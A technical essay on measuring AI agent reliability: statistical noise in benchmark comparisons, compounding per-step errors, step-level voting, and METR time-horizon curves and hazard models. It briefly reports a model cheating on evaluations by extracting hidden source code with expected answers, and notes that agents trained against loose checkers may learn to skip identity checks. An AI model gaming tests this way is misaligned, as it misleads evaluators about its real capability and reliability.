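These percentages probably include many false alarms. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions in a pair, although chance variation is much larger when p is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. In both pairs, a difference of two correct answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. A question with p = 0.5 before and after the update would reach that threshold by chance half the time.

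The study's permutation test was meant to rule out chance, but it seems to test whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the changes exceed noise. Its threshold for Qwen, 299 improvements, is what randomly flipping the direction of the 560 flagged changes would produce. The paper also gives two different totals for the number of changed questions for Llama, 426 and 591.

Still, many of the changes are too large to be luck. At least half of the flagged Llama questions changed by five or more answers out of ten, and chance alone would produce a change that large at most about 4% of the time. For Qwen, the median change was nine answers out of ten. The changes in both directions are therefore real, but their exact extent is uncertain.

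Cacioli also compared the Llama results with those from the common practice of asking each question once, with sampling randomness off. The single answers showed no change on 42% of the questions that the ten-run method flagged, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not reliable by the ten-run method. Because the ten-run labels are noisy, these figures measure disagreement between the two methods more than the error rate of either.

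Milletarì and Kundu used a separate error for each task, which is a better approach. Across their five business scenarios, 164 of 507 tasks changed by more than their 95% margins. Chance alone would produce around 25 such changes, so most of the 164 are probably real, but the test doesn't show which ones. Stricter thresholds for multiple comparisons, such as those the software library *evalci* (2026) applies when comparing models, would give a shorter list with fewer false alarms.

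### What it costs to verify high reliability

Failures become rarer as an agent improves, so measuring how often it fails takes more runs. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 such runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the number of runs needed without a failure is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so showing 99.9% reliability takes 3,000 runs and showing 99.999% takes 300,000. An evaluator who sees even one failure needs more runs than this.

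Comparing two reliable versions is even more expensive. For success rates p and q, the number of independent runs per version at 80% power and 5% significance is about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. Telling 70% from 90% takes about 60 runs of each version. Telling 99% from 99.5% takes about 4,700, although the second improvement halves the failure rate.

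In an experiment of that size, the old version would fail about 47 times and the new one about 23 times. Detecting a halving of any small failure rate takes roughly the same number of failures, so the number of runs needed rises tenfold each time the failure rate falls tenfold. Far fewer runs can be enough when failures are concentrated in a few tasks. For example, the old version's 1% failure rate might come entirely from one task in a hundred that it always fails, while the new version solves that task half of the time. A couple of dozen runs of that task would then usually reveal the improvement, but the evaluator would have to know which task to repeat.

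### Three of ten and six of ten

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have only a few long, expensive tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version (checkpoint) of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

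A scoreboard that records whether a model has ever completed the attack shows no change between April and May. The observed success rate doubled, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60% would take about 40 runs of each checkpoint, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run.

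A large p-value doesn't mean the checkpoints are equally capable, and other evidence suggests the newer one is better. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier one never did. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten runs, that difference alone has a p-value of about 0.21, but it also favors the newer checkpoint. AISI concludes that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change its estimates of frontier capabilities, which is probably right, though the counts on "The Last Ones" alone could not establish it.

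AISI also records how many steps each run completes, and the first checkpoint averaged 22 of 32. Step counts provide more information from each expensive run because they distinguish an attack that stalls at the last step from one that fails early.

### Runs that influence each other

All these calculations assume independent runs. If ten runs of the same task share leftover files or a common fault, so that their results have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as it would be with independent runs. In the example of 100 tasks with ten runs each, the standard error of the difference would rise from 2.2 to 3.1 points.

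Weak correlation across a whole batch of runs is a bigger problem. Suppose an evaluator runs the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and server load gives every pair of runs on the same day a correlation of just 0.01. With 1,000 runs a day, the variance is about 11 times what it would be if the runs were independent, and the standard error is 7.4 points, slightly worse than for one independent run per task. A difference in server load between the two days could then look like an improvement or hide a real one. Running both versions on the same days, in random order, mostly removes this problem.

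In the extreme case, a server stores its responses and reuses them when it receives the same prompt again, so ten runs may be one run copied ten times. A change that only turned on this storage would make the agent look perfectly consistent on the benchmark without helping users with new requests.

Tasks can also be related to each other. Many questions in the reading test DROP share a passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The usual remedy is to treat each group of related tasks as one unit when estimating the error.

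Comparing an agent with itself is one way to check the whole procedure. If the procedure regularly finds a significant difference between identical versions, its error bars are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, using two samples from the same model, and cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

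### Wrong answer keys

More runs reduce random error but not errors in the marking. If the answer keys for 2% of tasks reject correct work, even a perfect agent scores only 98%. Improvement on those tasks won't change the score, and the evaluator may mistake the marking errors for the agent's remaining failures.

A wrong answer key can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the answer key for a refund task contains the wrong amount, and the agent makes the same mistake in 30% of runs. A modification that reduces the mistake to 5% of runs lowers the measured success rate on the task by 25 percentage points.

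Loose marking can also produce a false gain. If a checker examines only the final balance, an agent that starts skipping the identity check may finish more refunds and score higher. The risk is greatest when developers train the agent with the same checker, because training then rewards whatever the checker accepts.

Random marking errors are a particular problem for pass^k. If an AI judge wrongly fails 5% of correct runs, an agent that always succeeds gets 95% on pass@1 but only 60% on pass^10. Switching to a better judge halfway through an experiment would therefore make the agent look more reliable even if it hadn't changed.

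There is some evidence of such problems in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), an agent looks overconfident when it confidently and correctly solves a task whose answer key is wrong. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, predictability scores rose for almost all agents. They conclude that marking errors can distort reliability measures more than they distort accuracy, although this result concerns the agents' stated confidence, not how consistently they succeed.

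Repeated runs help to find faulty answer keys. A task that a strong agent fails every time with the same answer is worth checking, and so is any task whose success rate rose or fell sharply between versions. If the evaluator has kept records of all runs, they can correct a key and re-mark both versions without running them again.

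## How fewer errors per step lengthen the tasks an agent can finish

In many tasks, each step builds on the one before. When an agent reconciles a month of invoices, for example, one mismatched payment can make the final balance wrong. A small drop in errors per step can let an agent finish much longer tasks of this kind while barely raising its score on a benchmark of short tasks.

### The simplest model

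Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, whatever happens on the other steps, and any error ruins the task. Two steps then both succeed with probability q × q, and n steps all succeed with probability qⁿ. To find the longest task that the agent finishes at a success rate s, set qⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(q).

| Success per step (q) | Score on a five-step task | Length at 80% success | Length at 50% success |
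|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 44 steps | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

Raising the per-step success rate q from 99% to 99.5% adds 2.4 points to the five-step score and doubles the length of task an agent can finish with either 50% or 80% probability. When q is close to 1, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate and the 80% length is about 0.22 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length at any success level.

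*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and uses it to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Each doubling of the 50% length requires a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last, from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to 99.875%. A chart of step accuracy would therefore flatten out while task length grew exponentially. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Both views fit the formula, because the success rate falls towards zero as tasks get longer for any q below 1, but how soon it does so depends heavily on q.

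Longer tasks also let an evaluator detect the improvement with fewer runs. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance, distinguishing 99% from 99.5% reliability per step takes about 940 runs of a five-step task for each version of the agent, but only about 110 runs of a fifty-step task. The total number of steps per version is similar (roughly 4,700 and 5,400), so using the longer task reduces the number of runs to set up and mark, but not the computation.

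### Testing execution on its own

Long real-world tasks also require planning and knowledge, and a model may fail them because it lacks either. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that supplies both, so that it tests only execution. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt, which pairs each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan is the sequence of words the model receives, one per turn. In each turn the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

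The researchers tracked task accuracy, which is the share of runs with no mistake so far. They also tracked turn accuracy, which is the share of turns in which the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

Among Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the simple model, that implies a q of at most about 95.5%. Accuracy on the first turn is a poor predictor of accuracy on later ones, partly because the first turn is easier, requiring the model only to add a number to zero. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones that did equally well at first.

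The models had almost no trouble looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when the researchers tested each operation alone. They had difficulty when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Longer conversations might be harder to process regardless of their content, or the model's own earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

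With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect, but their accuracy also fell when the researchers added errors to the history. Greater size had therefore largely removed the effect of length but not that of self-conditioning.

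In this experiment, thinking kept earlier errors from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for success instead of continuing a pattern, and the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh each time. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not fix the problem. Asking them to recheck the total each turn gave mixed results, because the checks used up the available context and sometimes contained mistakes.

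Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the simple model held, their step accuracies would be 99.99% and 99.95%. With only five numbers to add, they would score 99.9% and 99.7%, a difference few evaluators would notice.

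The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. To look for self-conditioning elsewhere, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of them looked like self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. Those shares are uncertain because an agent that keeps repeating a bad search may be influenced by its earlier mistakes, or it may not know what else to try.

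### Voting at every step

A developer can also reduce errors per step without changing the model, by asking it for each step several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

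The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in thinking, and had each call handle only one move. Each call received the rules, a short strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. For every move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other.

Suppose the right answer has probability q and a single wrong answer takes the rest. If the winner must lead by k votes, the right answer wins with probability

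1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵏ).

The researchers found error rates of around one in a thousand for answers of normal length. At that rate, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is effectively zero. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would leave about one wrong move in a million and a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of three would leave about one wrong move in a billion and a 99.9% chance.

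The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. A test of individual moves would have shown an improvement of only about 0.1 percentage points, from 99.9% to almost 100%. In theory, though, the number of moves the system had a 50% chance of completing without error rose from 693 to nearly 700 million.

The run took at least three votes per move, or more than three million in total. An unofficial summary of the paper, *Ingest*, puts the cost at about $3,500. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost of an n-step task grows in proportion to n × ln(n), slightly faster than the number of steps.

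Voting needs this few samples only when the steps are small. If one call had to return 1,000 moves, only 37% of the answers would be entirely correct, and the system would need far more samples to find matching answers. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

As with voting on whole answers, the right answer must also be more likely than any particular wrong one. The Hanoi run came closest to an error at move 10,241, which needed 18 votes. In the published sample responses, the model produced two wrong candidates, both by mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. It wrote the resulting position differently in each, so their votes did not count together.

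To reduce such shared mistakes, the system threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the entire puzzle. They were both wrong much more often when the researchers kept the long and badly formatted answers.

*LEAD* (2026) found that the same method fails on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where errors concentrate on a few hard steps. The votes on those steps converged on the same wrong answer, and adding more votes didn't help. Letting the model look a few moves ahead gave it a chance to catch its mistakes.

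Sinha and colleagues also got only small gains from majority voting at each turn of their running-sum task, using Gemma3 12B. One likely reason is that all the votes in a turn shared the same history, including any earlier errors, whereas Meyerson and colleagues started each move with only the current position. With two words per turn and no reasoning, the model also failed too often for the right answer to reliably win the vote.

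The Hanoi result is therefore strong evidence about executing a known procedure, but much weaker evidence about tasks where the agent has to find the procedure. Meyerson and colleagues began to study such tasks using multiplication, with model calls also proposing how to split each problem and voting on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones.

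### Does the error rate stay constant?

The simple model assumes that the hazard, an agent's chance of failing at the next step if it has not yet failed, is always 1 − q. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested this with nine models on four kinds of synthetic task of up to 32 steps. The tasks were updating account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, editing a string of text, and tracing a hidden chain of records by looking up one after another. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve of the form qⁿ fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold.

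That supports a constant hazard less strongly than it seems to. The best of three curves may still fit poorly, and qⁿ could fit better than a straight line or a threshold even if the hazard rose slightly.

On the record-tracing task, some models clearly departed from the formula. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on every chain of two or four lookups, 87% of those with eight, and 13% of those with sixteen. If q were constant, it should have completed about 76% of the sixteen-lookup chains. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67% to zero, when a constant q would have meant 45%. The percentages suggest only about 15 runs per length, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The agents may have become more error-prone as they went on, or some limit in the test setup may have stopped the longer runs.

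Mittal also reports that average step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and concludes that the hazard rises. This doesn't follow, because if an early mistake makes later answers wrong too, average accuracy falls even when the hazard is constant. A proper test would measure how often the next step fails in runs that are still free of errors.

The experiment in which Sinha and colleagues gave models fully correct histories comes closer to such a test. It suggests that, on their task, the hazard rose with length for small models but stayed low for at least 100 turns in the largest ones. How the hazard changes with length probably depends on both the model and the task, so an evaluator who wants to extrapolate should measure success at several lengths instead of calculating q from a single length.

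Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step ones from an average step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. The projected figures may be higher because they were calculated for each model and task and then averaged, so a few nearly perfect combinations would keep the average up. If so, they combine very good and very bad cases, and a typical agent would not perform like the average.

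### Correlated errors

*Beyond pass@1* gives a different reason why agents might do worse on long tasks than the simple model predicts. According to the paper, errors are positively correlated, meaning that an agent that makes one mistake tends to make more, so success falls faster than it would if errors were independent.

If the error rate of each step stays the same, positive correlation between errors makes an agent more likely to complete every step, because the errors fall in fewer runs. For example, if two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed in 81% of runs when they are independent and in 90% of runs when they always succeed or fail together.

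The same happens over many steps when some runs go better than others. Suppose an agent's step accuracy is 100% in half of its runs and 98% in the other half, perhaps because it chose a good approach at the start of the better runs. If all runs continue to the end, step accuracy averages 99%. After 69 steps, 62% of the runs are free of errors, compared with 50% if every run had a step accuracy of 99%. After 138 steps, the figures are 53% and 25%.

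The paper also gives a formula in which the chance of failure grows exponentially with the number of steps times the correlation. This formula cannot always hold, because its value grows without limit and a probability cannot exceed one.

The claim holds only if an agent can recover from early errors or finish the task despite them, and those errors make a later, fatal error more likely. If any error ruins the task, self-conditioning on past mistakes has no effect on the chance of success, which depends only on how the agent behaves while its history is still correct.

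This is plausible for real agents. A coding agent might misread a file, form a wrong theory of a bug and still have time to correct it, but work less well until it does. Suppose an agent fails in 0.5% of steps while it is on track, but each step also carries a 2% chance that it becomes confused, and from then on it fails in 5% of steps. It would complete 96.7% of five-step tasks. If q were constant, that score would imply 71% success on fifty-step tasks, but this agent would complete only 45% of them.

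The evidence in *Beyond pass@1* doesn't establish that this happens. The study tested ten open models on 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need. Its baseline treated long tasks (30 to 120 minutes) as four times the length of short ones (up to five minutes), so it predicted the long-task success rate by raising the short-task rate to the fourth power. In the example the study cites, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones, against a prediction of 33.0%.

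In the rest of the paper's results, however, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. Mistral 24B, for example, succeeded on 62.6% of them, against a prediction of 29.5%. On medium-length tasks, six models did worse than predicted, one of them by only a fraction of a percentage point.

These results don't show that errors are independent either. The baseline raises an average success rate to a power, which underestimates success when some tasks are much easier than others, as it does for pass^3.

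Human time is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long needed 15 to 25. And the short and long groups contain different tasks, so a difference in their success rates may reflect a difference in difficulty.

The researchers also point out that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. They interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but harder first subtasks would produce the same pattern. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by starting the same later step from a clean history and from one containing a small, repairable mistake, much as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

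### Recovery from mistakes

The assumption that no error can be repaired is the easiest to relax. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and fixes half of them before they do harm, only 0.5% of steps contain a fatal error. The 50% length is then 138 steps, the same as if the agent had made half as many mistakes. Fixing 90% of the mistakes would raise it to 693. A better checker can let an agent finish longer tasks just as a more accurate model can, and the final success rate alone doesn't show which of the two improved.

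How often agents recover from mistakes in practice is less certain. Mittal found that they rarely did on the synthetic tasks, but many of those tasks offered no natural way to discover a mistake. Real agents have more opportunities to discover mistakes through software tests and error messages.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs of 20 to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and scientific work. People marked the first mistake in each failed run. Reasoning and planning errors most often caused the run to fail. This fits the idea that early mistakes are hard to undo, but we cannot tell from failed runs alone how many similar mistakes agents repaired in runs that succeeded.

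Automatic checkers are not yet reliable enough to close the gap. In the same study, every AI judge was biased even on the simpler question of whether a run had failed, either flagging too many correct runs or missing real failures. A checker that rejects good work can introduce new errors, so its benefit depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake.

Removing old material from the agent's context is another way to limit the damage from earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues found that a model kept going for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, but Mittal found that shortening the history made the success rate fall faster as tasks got longer. The results may differ because the tasks do. In the running-sum task, the latest total contains everything the model needs, so older turns contribute mainly old errors. Mittal attributes the losses to removing the agent's own earlier reasoning,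 which it still needed. A developer who trims the context should check the effect on long tasks, because short ones have little history to remove.

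## Time horizons at different success rates

The number of steps in a task depends partly on the agent and its tools, so steps are a poor scale for comparing different kinds of work. METR instead measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's headline score, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that an agent completes half the time. The same data also give horizons at 80%, 20% or any other success rate, and a single change to an agent can raise the horizon at one success rate while lowering it at another.

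### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

According to METR's web page of its latest results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and times them on the tasks. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had too few valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

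The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. METR fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the human time t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here h is the 50% horizon, because S(t) equals one half when t = h. The steepness b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a graph with a logarithmic time axis, this is the S-shaped logistic curve. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate s:

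t = h × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/b).

The 80% horizon is therefore h divided by 4^(1/b), and the 20% horizon is h multiplied by 4^(1/b).

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, not the time an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at two hours is an average over tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

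The curve depends only on the average success rate at each task length, so it shares a limitation with pass@1. A modification that made results more repeatable without changing those averages would leave every horizon unchanged, so even the 80% horizon doesn't measure reliability in the narrow sense.

### One headline horizon, two different agents

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a modification raises b from 0.6 to 1.0 without changing h.

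| Success rate | Horizon with b = 0.6 | Horizon with b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 80% | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 20% | 605 minutes | 240 minutes |

The headline score doesn't change, but the 80% horizon grows by a factor of 2.5 and the 20% horizon shrinks by the same factor. The failure rate on five-minute tasks falls from 18% to 8%, and the success rate on eight-hour tasks falls from 22% to 11%.

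Whether this is an improvement depends on the work. Someone who delegates many short jobs without checking them would prefer the modified agent, but the original is better for someone who can run an eight-hour job repeatedly and recognize a good result. If runs are independent and each agent's success rate is the same across eight-hour tasks, the original has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, compared with 45% for the modified agent.

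### Published horizons and their limits

The values of b in the example are realistic. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reports METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were time horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5. METR's note on the impact of modelling assumptions on time horizons (Barry, 2026) gives the 50% value for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and a percentage change from which the 80% value follows.

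| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 70 minutes | 0.6 |

From the first model to the last, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. The gap between the two horizons widened across these three models, although METR describes the trends at the two success rates as very similar.

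Part of the widening comes from a change of tasks. The first two rows use METR's original suite of 170 tasks, and the third uses the 1.1 suite. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refits both data sets and estimates GPT-5's 50% horizon at 121 minutes on the old suite and 241 on the new one. The same fits imply 80% horizons of 35 and 42 minutes. The new tasks, with mostly new runs, thus doubled GPT-5's headline score, the 50% horizon, but raised its 80% horizon by only 20%.

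METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 1.1 suite. It added the warning in May 2026 when it added Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. According to METR's January 2026 announcement, the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

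Even below 16 hours, the estimates are rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Most of this uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. Two versions of one agent would be tested on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task should be more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

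Cheating can affect the estimated time horizon more than the choice of tasks does. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR caught the model cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated such runs, and METR did not consider any of these values reliable.

METR has since begun to move beyond the 1.1 suite. In September 2026, it based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes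 much longer and more open-ended tasks, so horizons from the 1.1 suite are not directly comparable with the new ones.

### How the fitted curve affects the horizons

METR's curve has only two parameters, so results on short tasks affect the estimates for long ones. Barry showed this by changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success in Opus 4.6's results. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A modification that only eliminated these failures would therefore have lowered the headline score, the 50% horizon, by a quarter.

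This happens because the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If the agent sometimes fails them, the method produces a flatter curve, which stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to correct the error. Among the models Barry examined, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial fall, probably because it was closest to the suite's limit.

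Kwa (2026) points out in a METR note that better results on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the whole fitted curve, including the part that describes shorter tasks, on which the agent performs as well as before. A change in the published 80% horizon therefore does not prove that performance changed on tasks of about that length.

Barry tried about a dozen other ways to fit the data, including curves with a built-in failure rate on trivial tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR had already corrected a term in its own fit that made every curve slightly too flat. That correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

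To compare the methods, Barry refitted each curve without one family of similar tasks and used it to predict the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same b for every model gave the best predictions, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is noise. But a shared b also gives every model the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, so this method could not detect a real change like the one in the example.

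Errors in the human times add to the problem. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A task labelled as ten minutes might really take half an hour, and an agent's failures on it flatten the curve. One attempt to remove this effect lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. Barry stresses that both corrections are very uncertain.

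The same proportional increase in human time can also correspond to a large or small increase in difficulty for AI. Using data from 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours. In the example above, the 80% horizon rises from 6 to 15 minutes, which is within the range where difficulty barely rose, so on METR's tasks a small gain in success could produce that increase.

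An evaluator testing a modification can avoid many of these problems by comparing the two versions' success rates directly on short, medium and long tasks. The fitted curve is a useful summary, but the evaluator should check it against the observed rates before claiming that reliability improved on short or long tasks.

### Half-lives and falling hazards

Ord applied the model of a fixed error rate per step to METR's data, using minutes of human time as the steps. In this model, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

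In this model, the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve overall, but he did not test this formally.

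People seemed to do better on long tasks than the constant hazard model predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord says a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so the correct figure is 0.4% and the gap is larger than he states.

If the hazard is constant, halving it doubles every horizon. In the web version of the paper, Ord incorrectly claims that this is true of any curve. With METR's curve and b = 1, halving the hazard at every point would triple the 50% horizon but multiply the 80% horizon by only 2.25.

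In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a common model of how long things last before they fail:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), falls as the task goes on (k < 1), or rises (k > 1). Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

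The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% horizon. Consider an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. On eight-hour tasks, it would succeed 6% of the time under a constant hazard and 20% of the time under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. On 12-minute tasks, it would succeed 93% and 84% of the time, respectively. Its 99% horizon would be about 1.7 minutes under a constant hazard but only about six seconds under the Weibull curve.

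Ord notes that the Weibull curve also gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's logistic curve, although the logistic curve fits the data slightly better. He concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Why one curve can't reveal the direction of the hazard

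A curve based on many different tasks can suggest that the hazard falls over time even if it doesn't fall during any single task. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks have a hazard of 4% per minute and the other half 0.5% per minute. The average success rate is 42% on one-hour tasks and 28% on two-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, 42% at one hour would mean only 17% at two hours. The decline is slower because nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easier half, where the success rate falls slowly with length.

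Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao turned it into a proof. Each task has its own difficulty Z, and the agent's success probability on a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z × (t/λ)^k).

In this equation, k describes the hazard within a single task, whereas Hamilton's k describes the average curve over all tasks. Zhao proves that a suitable spread of difficulties can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever k is at least b. A curve with b = 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) or a rising one (k = 2). A curve with b above 1 is compatible only with a rising hazard.

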